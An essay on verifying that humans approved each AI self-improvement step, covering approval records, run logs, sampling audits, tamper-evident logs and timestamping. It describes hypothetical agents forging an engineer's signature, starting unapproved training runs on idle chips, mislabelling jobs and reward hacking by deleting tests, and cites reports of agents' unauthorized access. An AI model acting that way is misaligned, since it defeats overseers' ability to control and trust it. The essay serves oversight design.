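# Verifying that humans approved each step of AI self-improvement

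## What would a verifier have to confirm?

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to make AI systems more capable. Proposed international limits would forbid it unless a human approves each improvement. If a company says it met this condition, a verifier has to check the claim, which involves several tasks. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor, an international body or another state.

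The wording comes from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China and the West. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted it. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), those attending included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. They agreed on a list of "red lines", published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first is that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so the rule also covers a model that builds its successor.

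The scientists wrote that no system should "be able to" improve itself without approval. Taken literally, this means a company with a signature for every improvement would still fail if its models could have gone ahead without one. Records can establish what happened, but showing that a model could not have improved itself without approval takes some kind of technical barrier. The scientists also asked for assistance, so on a strict reading, a person who only signs does not meet the requirement. They did not specify how much assistance would be enough.

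They also did not define approval. They wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above set thresholds, and they put the burden of proof on developers. A year later, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) returned to the red line in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* and wrote that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear".

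### How AI takes part in building AI

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its behavior. A training run sets the weights. It is a computing job, run on large numbers of chips, that repeatedly gives the model examples or tasks, scores the results and adjusts the weights toward better scores. The job periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that engineers can resume after a crash or compare versions. In much of current training, the model attempts a task and a program called a reward function scores the attempt. A reward function that scores the wrong thing therefore trains the model to do the wrong thing.

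Internal deployment is when a company uses a model in its own work, either before selling it or without ever selling it. Many of these models work as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, writing and running code and reading the results, without waiting for an instruction each time. An agent with access to the company's systems can prepare training data, run experiments and rewrite the code that trains the next model.

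Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the codebase of Anthropic, the company that makes it, in September 2026, according to a stock-market filing summarized in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In May the company had put the share at 80% (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Code contributed per engineer had risen to more than 45 times its 2024 level, which gives some idea of how much there now is to review.

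Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic measures AI involvement in all of its AI research and development on a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026, for Reuters) reports that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of this work and collaborated with humans on more than 90%, while none of it ran fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. The share that Claude led had been below 1% in February.

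The 26% figure needs some care because a Claude model graded Claude's work, using records that Anthropic supplied. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 groupings at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how the work got done, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. It would be a mistake to rely on the exact number, though the direction is harder to dispute. Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) reports a similar account from OpenAI, where an employee described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running experiments that humans direct.

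The definition of "led" matters more for approval than the percentage does. According to the Associated Press's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), Anthropic defines it to mean that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. In such a case, the prompt is the only thing the person has certainly seen.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes the full loop, known as recursive self-improvement, as one AI system designing and creating a better one, which then designs and creates a better one still. The Associated Press found that some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into the making of models, while others apply it only when AI does the job fully autonomously. Under the loose definition, the Beijing red line covers ordinary engineering at any company that uses AI to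 write its training code, but under the strict one it covers nothing that Anthropic has so far measured in its own work.

A rule about approval can avoid this dispute by applying to each improvement step, meaning a change to a model, or to the code, data or methods that produce models, that is intended to make AI systems more capable. The unit of approval has to be about that large anyway, because agents make too many decisions for staff to approve one by one. According to Soni, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automated monitor screened them.

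### Five claims inside one

A hypothetical case shows what the claim "a human approved it" has to cover. An AI agent at a company notices that the company's coding model stops too early on long tasks. The agent writes a new reward function that gives partial credit for each software test the model's code passes, tests it on a small model, and files a proposal with a summary of the results at 3:50 p.m. An engineer signs the proposal at 4:05. At 4:20, a training run starts on 2,000 chips. Nine days later, the company has a better coding model, and the company's AI agents start using it.

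The company now reports that a human approved the improvement and that it improves its models in no other way. For that to be true in the sense that the Beijing scientists presumably meant, five things have to hold:

1. A real person gave the approval.
2. The approval came before the step.
3. The approval covered the step that the company actually took.
4. No improvement step escaped approval.
5. The approval was substantive.

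Later sections test each claim against the records, devices and audits that might support it. The example already shows how each can fail.

A verifier would first have to confirm that a person gave the approval. The company holds an approval record, the stored evidence that a named person authorized a specified improvement step at a stated time. Here the record is a digital signature, which shows only that someone or something used the engineer's signing key. The agent works on the same network, and if it can reach her logged-in session, it can produce an identical signature. A script she wrote to approve routine requests can do the same. That case is harder to judge because she did choose to write the script, but it would still be odd to call the result explicit approval of a reward function she never saw.

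The signature is recorded at 4:05 and the start at 4:20, but both times come from clocks that the company controls, and an engineer who forgot to sign on Tuesday could do it on Thursday and enter Tuesday's time. It is also unclear where the step begins. The agent had already tried the reward function on a small model, and that trial was itself a training run, perhaps one that nobody approved. Engineers would be signing all day if every trial needed approval, but exempting all trials would let an agent make many improvements without it. One way to draw the line, similar to the thresholds that the Beijing scientists proposed for registering training runs, is to require approval above some amount of computing power, though smaller runs would then need no approval.

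Suppose next that the run crashes on the third day. The agent finds a bug in the reward function, fixes it and restarts from the last checkpoint, but the engineer approved the earlier version. The fix may be trivial, or it may determine whether the model earns credit for deleting a test that it cannot pass. To confirm that the approval covered this step, a verifier would have to tie the signature to particular code, data, a starting checkpoint and a run size, and then establish that the run used exactly those. A vague approval is easier for the company to comply with but gives everyone else less assurance. For example, a signature under "improve the coding model", which is about as specific as a high-level prompt, would cover almost any change.

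All this concerns one run that left a record. If another agent used idle chips the same week to train a second model, and nobody wrote it down, even perfect evidence about the Tuesday signature would not reveal the second run. A verifier must therefore also confirm completeness, meaning that the records leave out no improvement step that took place. Reading approved cases cannot establish this, however many there are, because completeness is a negative claim about everything the company's computers did. The verifier needs something independent to compare the records with, such as a measure of what the chips were doing.

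Completeness also depends on what counts as a step. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, sorts the research partly by what the system improves: its outputs, its learned behavior, the software around the model, or the research process itself. Only some of these improvements change the model's weights. A government register of training runs would therefore miss a step in which an agent made a model more capable by giving it better tools and left its weights unchanged.

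A verifier would still have to confirm that the engineer's fifteen-minute review was substantive, meaning that she had the information, time, competence and power to refuse, and used them. An approval is nominal if it was given without any examination that could have led to refusal, and the signature looks the same in both cases. In the example, the agent wrote the reward function, ran the trial and wrote the summary, so unless the engineer opened the code herself, she approved the agent's account of its own work. Because the reward function gives partial credit for passing tests, a careful reviewer would ask whether the model could raise its score by weakening the tests, and would look through some of the trial's outputs to find out. If she did this, it may have left traces, but there is probably no record of whether she felt free to hold up 2,000 chips.

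Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. A company might have valid signatures for only a tenth of its improvement steps, or signatures for every step from people who didn't think before signing.

### What Clymer and colleagues would require

Two of the four recommendations from Clymer and colleagues bear on the claims that are hardest to support, though they were not written as a test for approval. The first, which concerns substance, is that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe, even as agents take over the process. Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand these facts as well as know them, and not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. An engineer who had read only the agent's summary would not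 meet this standard.

The other recommendation, which concerns completeness, is that developers should have robust tools to detect internal agents that egregiously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs. It addresses the danger of "unauthorized internal deployment", in which an agent takes computing power intended for experiments and uses it for dangerous purposes, or compromises the servers so that developers no longer know what code is running on them. The tools might include monitoring and limits on the computing power for each experiment, and they have to withstand agents that try to defeat them. The recommendation falls short of completeness because tools built to catch egregious misuse may well miss a small unapproved run.

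Under this proposal, both safeguards should be in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. A company has reached that point if it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic's 26% is a share of tasks, not a loss of productivity, so it can't show whether the company has reached that point. But with Claude writing over 90% of the code, it would not be surprising if it had.

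### A regulator and a foreign state

How many of the five claims a verifier can check depends heavily on who the verifier is. A regulator can order the company to hand over its logs, question the engineer under oath, send inspectors and punish a false answer, but only if the law gives it those powers. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no mechanism for assessing models used inside companies.

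A foreign state usually cannot compel the company to do anything. It relies on what the company publishes, what the company's own government passes on, what an agreement entitles it to, and what its intelligence services find out. It must also consider that the company and its government may be deceiving it together, a possibility that a domestic regulator can mostly ignore. Heads of state have shown interest through a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", to which Brakel (2026) responded in *We must pressure AI companies*, but that interest does not give them access. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, points out that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

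Even an invited outsider can pass on only part of what it sees. The evaluator METR examined internal evidence on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and the company then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's reason, that the information could accelerate other AI developers. The same objection would apply to the Tuesday signature. To prove that the engineer approved this particular reward function, the company would ordinarily have to show it to someone, and a foreign state may have AI companies that want to see it.

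## What records does an AI improvement leave?

Companies that train large models produce many records to help engineers work out why a run failed, not to prove anything. The Tuesday reward function would leave about nine kinds of record between the agent's proposal and the company's agents starting to use the new model. The agent whose work the engineer has to approve could produce most of them.

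### From proposal to use

The first record is an experiment plan, a document or ticket that sets out the proposed change, why it is expected to help, the computing power it needs and the result that would count as success. In this case, the agent wrote the plan at 3:50 p.m. A plan is evidence of what its writer intended, but not that anyone followed it. Small trials often have no plan.

Software teams keep their code in a version-control system, which stores each code change with a name, a time and a hash. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes, so it is good evidence of exactly what the reward function contained. The name is much weaker evidence of who made the change, because in Git, the most widely used system, whoever makes the change can enter any name. There may also be a code review, which records any comments and the account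 that approved the change. An agent can write the code and the comments, and it can also approve the change if the company has given its account that right.

Human review comments on code seem to be getting scarcer. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that, up to June 2026, leading open-source AI projects were adding more code but getting fewer human review comments per line, with far lower rates for automated accounts. Private code may differ. Even a careful review does not show that the run used the reviewed code, because a person or an agent can start a job from a copy with later edits that never reached version control.

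A data manifest lists the datasets that go into a run, with their versions and, ideally, a hash for each file. A person or an agent can write it. Agents at the leading companies already generate and filter training data, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. The manifest for the Tuesday run would be less informative than usual because it can list only the coding tasks. The model learns from its own attempts at those tasks, which do not exist until the run is under way.

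The run configuration is the file of settings, such as the starting checkpoint, the number of chips, the code version and the reward function, that the training program reads when it starts. People and agents usually make one by copying and editing the previous one. The program acts on these settings, so the configuration is closer to what happened than the plan is. But someone can override a setting at launch or change it at a restart, so a copy that the program saves after loading everything is better evidence than the file someone prepared.

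The job scheduler is the program that assigns a company's chips to waiting jobs. It automatically logs the account that submitted each job, the machines the job ran on, its start and end times, and whether it finished or crashed. These entries are among the harder records to fake, because an agent would normally need administrator rights to forge one. The log is also the closest thing many companies have to a list of training runs. But an entry proves only that, for example, 2,000 chips were assigned to a job under a certain account from 4:20 p.m. An agent may have submitted the job through an engineer's account, and a job named "evaluation" may actually be training a model. The log also omits machines the scheduler doesn't control, such as chips rented from a cloud provider on a separate account.

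While the job runs, the training program writes metrics every few steps, such as the average reward and training speed. If an agent wrote the program, it also chose which metrics to log. The crash on the third day would appear as a gap in the metrics, perhaps followed by a jump if the new code scores attempts differently. The metrics would not show why the reward was rising, because it rises whether the model is solving problems or deleting tests.

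The training program also saves checkpoints, which are the best evidence that training took place, because some process must have produced the new weights. A hash of a checkpoint file identifies the weights, but tracing them back to the code, the data or the person responsible is much harder. Checkpoints are also very large, so companies tend to delete most of the intermediate ones, possibly including the one from which the agent restarted the run.

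Evaluation results come from programs that give the new model a series of tests and score its answers. Agents do much of this work too. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents generate test data and environments, and summarize, filter and analyze the findings. A score is evidence of how one checkpoint did on one test, but the results may omit tests that someone ran and then dropped.

Finally, somebody decides to use the model. The record of this decision might be the minutes of a meeting, or one line in a settings file that determines which model the company's agents call. An agent could edit that line. The edit proves that someone or something changed the setting, but not why. The decision to use the model is arguably the most important step, because the new model then helps to build the next one. Pistillo and colleagues list the choice of a checkpoint as the basis for further development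 among their examples of consequential decisions.

### Run records and decision logs

The scheduler entry, configuration, metrics and checkpoints are training-run records. Together they can establish what the company did, for example that it ran this code on these chips from this checkpoint for nine days. They don't contain the reasons, and the only person they identify is the account holder. A decision log, whose core is the approval record, records who authorized each improvement step, when, on what evidence and why.

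Neither the run records nor the decision log is enough alone. Perfect run records for the Tuesday case would show a job under the engineer's account, but the account name, like the signature, doesn't establish that she acted herself. The decision log would show that she approved a certain reward function because a small trial went well, but the company could still have run a different one, or run the approved one twice. The log alone also can't establish that she signed before 4:20, which requires signatures and timestamps.

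Pistillo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of work that companies are handing to agents: doing the research, reviewing it, and making decisions about it. They read the public evidence as showing that companies are close to handing over the research completely, while senior people such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. If that is right, agents and automatic systems produce most of the run records, but people still write the most important entries in the decision log. That may change, because an agent can draft a justification as easily as it can write code. The log would look complete even if a person had only signed a justification that an agent wrote.

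Keeping every record is not enough, because somebody has to read them. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the rate of flags that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total, so people read at most about one in a million. These are safety reviews, not approvals of improvements, so the figure doesn't show how many improvements went unapproved, but it does show that a verifier cannot expect to find out by reading transcripts. Searching the records afterwards is also expensive. OpenAI's review of its agents' unauthorized access spans 50 petabytes of data and costs over $500,000 a day, according to *OpenAI's cleanup signals a shift to outside oversight* (Linford, 2026), which links to the Guardian's reporting.

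### Improvements that need no training run

Some improvement steps involve no training, so they leave no training-run records. A model's behavior depends on its prompt, the written instructions it receives with a task, and on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists the design of agent pipelines and harnesses among the AI research that agents now speed up or automate.

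Suppose the company's agent had instead dealt with the coding model's habit of stopping too early on long tasks by adding a line to its standard instructions. The line tells the model to keep a list of unfinished work and check it before stopping. The edit takes a minute and may make the model noticeably better by the afternoon, but it creates no new checkpoint and no training job for the scheduler to record. If the company keeps its prompts under version control, the edit leaves a code change. If the instructions are in a shared notes file that agents update for one another, the next edit may overwrite the only evidence outside the agent's own transcript.

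A company could make up for the missing run record by treating prompts, tools and shared notes as code, so that each change is recorded, and letting agents load only versions that someone has approved. But most such edits are trivial, and it's hard to tell from the text which ones make the system more capable. Testing the system before and after each edit would help, but the company would have to test a very large number of edits. I expect a workable rule would cover changes to the prompts and tools that many agents share, even though it would miss some smaller improvements.

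### Matching runs with approvals

Once a company has both kinds of record, a verifier can compare them, and it matters which one the verifier starts from.

To find unapproved runs, the verifier takes each job in the scheduler's list and looks for an approval that covers it. For example, if an agent used idle chips to train a second model, that job would turn up with no approval, provided that the scheduler recorded it.

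To find runs that departed from what a person approved, the verifier starts with each approval, finds the run or runs that relied on it, and compares the code hash, the data, the starting checkpoint and the number of chips. In the Tuesday example, the scheduler would show two jobs under one approval number after the crash, so a check that looked only for a number would pass both. Comparing code hashes would reveal that the second job used a reward function the engineer never approved. The same comparison turns up approvals that somebody reused for a later run, and approvals with no run. An approval with no run may only mean that the company dropped the idea, but it could also mean that the run took place somewhere not on the list.

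Matching jobs to approvals is harder when one approval covers a lot of work. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits of research "contributions", which they define by purpose and effect instead of size. They note that a single contribution may include hundreds of code changes or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. Approving work at that level can be sensible, since no one could sign for each run separately. But the company then has to attach the approval's number to every job when it starts, and the approval has to set limits that a verifier can check each job against, such as a maximum amount of computing power.

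Software can check the numbers and hashes for every run. Other checks take a person's time, for example reading a code change to see whether it fits the description that the engineer approved. For those, the verifier can take a random sample. Let f be the fraction of runs that lack a valid approval and n the number of runs that the verifier checks. The chance that one randomly chosen run is properly approved is 1 − f. The chance that all n of them are is (1 − f)^n, if the list is long compared with the sample. The chance of finding at least one unapproved run is therefore

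1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of runs lack approval, checking 300 runs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The same number of checks gives about the same chance whether a company has ten thousand runs or a million.

Sampling works less well when unapproved runs are rare. If one run in a thousand lacks approval, 300 checks find one only about 26% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes about 3,000 checks. If there is a single unapproved run among 10,000, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. This last case is presumably the most important one for a red line on self-improvement, since one large run matters more than hundreds of small ones. So it would make sense to check every run above a certain size and sample only the rest.

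The formula also assumes that the checker recognizes every unapproved run they examine. If the checker misses half of them, the 95% falls to about 78%.

A more serious problem is that the verifier can only sample runs that are on the list. Suppose a company carried out 10,000 runs, 100 of them without approval, and left those 100 off the list it gave the verifier. Every check would pass, even if the verifier checked all 9,900 listed runs. Random sampling is a good way to estimate how many listed runs lack approval, but it gives no evidence that the list is complete. That requires an independent measure of what the chips were doing.

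### What companies disclose about their research

Outsiders cannot do this matching from what AI companies publish. The fullest public account of how Anthropic's research works is probably Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's page on recursive self-improvement (covered in Fortune, 2026). It describes a project in which agents designed every experiment and setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played" (quoted in Pistillo et al.). The decision log for such a project might contain one human entry, at the beginning, with all the later choices in the agents' transcripts.

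OpenAI describes a similar division of labor. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company says that agents write code and run experiments, while humans set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy systems. This describes who does what in general, but a verifier would need to know who decided on a particular run.

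CSET's point about patchy, voluntary releases applies here too, and Pistillo and colleagues add that each company chooses its own measures. The reports that accompany new models cover individual models at public release, not how the company organizes its research. It is also unclear which decisions the companies have committed to leaving to humans. Anthropic has said that it is considering requiring human review and approval of "certain decisions" but has not said which. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published by TIME in October 2026, covers a report on the companies' work toward self-improving AI. The article's summary describes that report as offering "a rare look".

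The companies' own records may not be good enough for this purpose. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption and places Anthropic at step 3, moving toward step 4. Bodkin and colleagues point out that at step 3 people manage by exception, and the process doesn't require documentation a human can understand. This describes a way of working and is not an audit of Anthropic's files, so I wouldn't put too much weight on it. But a company that works this way could keep complete run records and still have very little in its decision log.

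### Do directors already have to keep such records?

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that company directors should already be asking for these records, whatever governments decide about red lines. It relies on the law of Delaware, where almost all of the companies closest to self-improving AI are incorporated. Under a duty that dates from a 1996 decision known as *Caremark*, directors can be liable if they utterly fail to set up a reasonable system for reporting serious risks to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

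A 2019 case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, added that where a risk is critical to the company's business, the system for monitoring it has to reach the board itself. According to the Stanford article, the safety and controllability of self-improving AI could plausibly count as such a risk at a company whose main product depends on it. Directors would then have to make sure that management had controls such as logs that nobody can alter, a traceable history for each model, a procedure for approving changes, and a point at which a human can stop the AI from modifying itself. If each round of self-modification overwrites the evidence of the last, managers have nothing to audit or report to the board. A later case extended the duty to corporate officers within their own areas, so it might also apply to the technology chief who designed the AI system.

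The argument has considerable merit as advice to boards but is much less certain as a statement of what the law requires, as the article acknowledges. Nobody has yet asked a court to apply the duty to self-improving AI. *Marchand* arose from an immediate danger to physical safety, and Delaware courts have not automatically extended it to software. Shareholders of SolarWinds, whose compromised software updates let attackers into thousands of customers' networks, sued its directors on this theory and lost because they had not alleged specific facts showing bad faith. Courts also generally let boards choose which controls to adopt, provided that some reasonable system exists.

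Even if a court accepted the argument, the duty would fall short of what a verifier needs. A verifier needs a record of every improvement step, but a board can satisfy the duty with a good-faith reporting system that misses some. Directors also owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so it gives a regulator or a foreign state no right to see anything. California's SB 53 goes a little further by requiring the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those summaries are not lists of runs or approvals.

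The duty might still affect which records exist. According to the Stanford article, the case against directors would be strongest if someone had specifically warned them that a design would make the system impossible to monitor, and they went ahead without adequate controls. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to put such a warning in writing and to ask the board to record its answer.

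## Can records prove that approval came first?

In an ordinary database, an approval entered on Thursday but dated Tuesday looks exactly like one entered on Tuesday. The difference matters because an engineer who signs after the run can no longer prevent it, and she will find it hard to object to a model that already exists and works. A company that can backdate approvals could also create them only for the runs that a regulator asks about.

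### How backdated stock options came to light

In the 1990s and 2000s, many American companies falsified the dates on which they had approved stock options. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. The lower the price that day, the more the option is worth. The companies looked back over recent weeks, picked a day when the price had been low and wrote that date on the grant.

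Economists noticed because they had share prices, which the companies could not edit. Prices tended to fall before the official grant date and rise after it. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-1072*, an early study attributed this to executives timing their grants just before good news. Erik Lie then examined 5,977 grants to chief executives and found the same pattern even in the part of the price movement that came from the market as a whole. Executives may know their own company's news, but they can hardly forecast the whole market. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* recounts Lie's conclusion that companies must have set the dates retroactively, unless executives could make such forecasts.

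Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common this was. For each of 39,888 grants, they compared the return over the 20 trading days after the official date with the return over the 20 days before it. If the dates are honest, the later return should be the lower one about half the time. Suppose that a fraction p of the grants are manipulated and that the later return is always higher for those. The fraction q with a lower later return is then (1 − p)/2, so

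p = 1 − 2q

About 43% of the grants had a lower later return, which puts the estimate of p at 13.6%. Heron and Lie also estimated that 29.2% of the companies had manipulated at least one grant. The method can estimate how common false dates are, but it can't identify which dates are false.

From 29 August 2002, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required executives to report stock option grants within two business days. Among unscheduled grants priced at the market, which are the easiest to backdate profitably, the estimated share that were manipulated fell from 23.0% before the rule to 10.0% after it. Under the rule, the estimate was 7.0% for grants reported on time and 19.9% for late ones. Backdating itself explains some of that gap, because a grant backdated by three weeks is necessarily reported late. For grants reported within one day, which nobody could backdate by more than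 a day, the estimate was 0.3%.

The report to the Commission served as a timestamp from an outside party. For AI training, the window would have to be much narrower, because the engineer in the Tuesday example signed only fifteen minutes before the run started. A verifier could not rely on statistics instead, because there is no public price to compare with a company's approval dates.

### From hashes to public logs

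The tools for a narrower window are decades old, and the simplest is the hash. If the company computes a hash of the engineer's approval at 4:05 and gives it to an outsider, any later change to the approval will produce a hash that doesn't match the outsider's copy. This works only if nobody can feasibly find two documents with the same hash. A hash kept only in the company's own database adds little, because whoever edits the approval can compute a new one.

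A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The engineer keeps her private key secret and uses it to compute the signature from the text of the approval. Anyone with her public key can then check that the matching private key signed exactly that text. But the date is part of the text, so whoever has the private key can put any date on an approval and sign it.

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so a forger who changes one approval must also recompute every later entry. A company that controls the log can do that quickly, so the chain helps only if an outsider holds a recent hash from it.

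Checking a long chain takes a lot of data, which is why most modern logs use a Merkle tree. The logging software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. If a verifier holds the root of an eight-entry log and wants to check the third entry, the company supplies the hash of the fourth entry, the combined hash of the first two and the combined hash of the last four. The verifier hashes the third entry, combines it step by step with these three hashes, and checks that the result equals the root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the example of a log with 80 million events, where proving that one event is present might take 800 megabytes with a chain and took 3 kilobytes with the paper's tree.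 A similarly short proof can show that today's log still contains everything that was in yesterday's.

None of this establishes the time, but a company can do so by using a timestamping authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out a standard protocol for this. The company sends the hash of a document, and the authority adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result, called a token. The authority never sees the document and does not name the requester in the token. A company could therefore timestamp the approval of a secret reward function without revealing anything about it.

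A dishonest authority could still put a false time on a token. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) had already proposed two remedies, one of which is to include in every certificate some data from the certificates before it. To backdate an approval, the authority would then have to get the approval's hash into certificates that other customers already hold. The only fraud left is to fabricate a chain of certificates so long that no challenger will follow it to the end.

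The other remedy uses randomly chosen witnesses instead of a central authority. The document's hash selects k witnesses at random from a large group, and each of them signs the time. If a fraction ε of the group would lie, a forger has to try about (1/ε)^k documents before finding one whose hash selects only liars. With 20 witnesses and a tenth of the group willing to lie, that is about 10^20 documents. Rival states could be among the witnesses, which might make this remedy attractive for an international agreement.

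Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggest combining many customers' hashes in a tree and printing the root in a newspaper, since libraries keep copies that nobody can take back. If someone breaks the hash function, every old timestamp comes into doubt, so the owner has to timestamp the document and its certificate again with a newer method before the old one is broken. An agreement meant to last for decades would need to provide for these renewals.

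Certificate Transparency is a working system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to recognize genuine websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) explains that the logs cannot prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they let the website's owner notice it. Browsers are eventually meant to refuse any unlogged certificate, which would leave authorities little choice but to log every one they issue. An AI company has no such incentive to log its training runs, because its chips will run a job whether or not it is logged.

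A company could also show a regulator and an auditor different versions of its log, each internally consistent. To catch this, Crosby and Wallach propose that the people who add entries pass each signed root to auditors, who compare the roots. Their design doesn't require anyone to trust the company that keeps the log, but it does need at least one incorruptible auditor. The auditors must also keep checking, because tampering goes unnoticed if nobody examines the log.

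### Recording who reviewed a change

Software companies use tools to record a program's provenance, meaning how it was made and from what. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes the three main systems. With in-toto, whoever carries out a step in making the software signs a statement about it, so users can check that the expected steps produced the program. SLSA is a specification that uses such statements to describe how a program was built. Sigstore issues short-lived signing keys tied to people's existing identities and records the signatures in a public log.

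In November 2025, SLSA (2025) added a "source track" in version 1.2 of its specification. This track, the part of the specification closest to human approval, covers how people write, review and manage code. The requirements in SLSA's *Source* distinguish a "trusted person", a human whom the organization authorizes to propose and approve changes, from a "trusted robot", which is automation authorized to act in defined contexts. An approval rule for AI needs this distinction, but the organization decides which accounts belong to people. The requirements also don't cover code from before the organization adopted the track, so a company could adopt it today and still have years of unreviewed code.

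Other projects extend provenance to training. *Sentry* (2025) describes Google's Model Transparency initiative, which proposes using Sigstore and SLSA for machine learning. In *Atlas* (2025), software signs a record of each change to the data and the model, from preparation to deployment, and sends it to a public log. The training platform in *AIBoMGen* (2026) issues a signed list of ingredients and an in-toto statement for every job, though so far it handles only classification and regression on tables and images. These projects record how a model was made, but a company would have to add the human approval as another signed step.

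*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to the scale of real training. Its software adds a signed record to a hash chain at every update of the weights and occasionally repeats an update to check it. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights, and it made the largest run take at most 1.19 times as long. If the company put the hash of the approval in the first record, all the later records would depend on it. But the practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines. This may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, which Liu and Sharma had in mind, but it is a lot to assume of a large AI company backed by a government.

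Good provenance records can still mislead a verifier about approval. Koch (2026) warns in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* against automatically accepting provenance statements as proof of human authority. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose signed records of everything an AI agent did to produce a code change. Each record must name an accountable owner but need not name a reviewer, and in their example the owner and reviewer are the same person.

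### Making the weights depend on the approval

Suppose the engineer's approval has a timestamp of 4:06. This proves that the approval existed by then, but the run's 4:20 start time still comes from the company's own clock. The run might have started on Monday, so the verifier has no proof that it came after the approval.

According to Bayer and colleagues, showing that something happened after a certain moment requires it to incorporate information that nobody could have predicted before that moment. In a training run, the random seed is a convenient place for such information. It is the starting number from which the training program derives all its random choices, such as the order of the training examples. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the settings, including the seed, and the sequence of training data almost entirely determine the final weights. If the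 seed is derived from the approval, the weights therefore depend partly on the approval too.

For the Tuesday run, it could work like this:

1. The agent prepares an approval form with the hashes of the code, the data list, the configuration and the starting checkpoint, along with a maximum number of chips and an expiry time. The configuration leaves the seed blank, because it does not exist yet.
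2. The engineer signs the form at 4:05.
3. The company sends the hash of the signed form to an outside timestamping authority, which returns a token at 4:06.
4. The launch program hashes the form, the signature and the token together and uses the result as the seed.
5. The run starts at 4:20, and the training program derives its random choices from that seed.

In symbols, with H for the hash function,

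seed = H(form, signature, token)

Anyone who has the three items can recompute the seed and work out the order in which the run should have used its data. They then need evidence that the run followed that order, for example from re-running part of it, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a check that needs less computing. A language model briefly does unusually well on the examples it has just seen, so its checkpoints contain traces of the order. The paper's new tests would use about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself.

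Deriving the training seed from a hash of the approval form, signature and token rules out an approval written afterwards. Someone who trained the model on Monday would already have used a seed, and couldn't feasibly compose a form, signature and token that hash to it. The hash must include the signature. Otherwise, the agent could fill in the form, start the run and collect the engineer's signature on Thursday.

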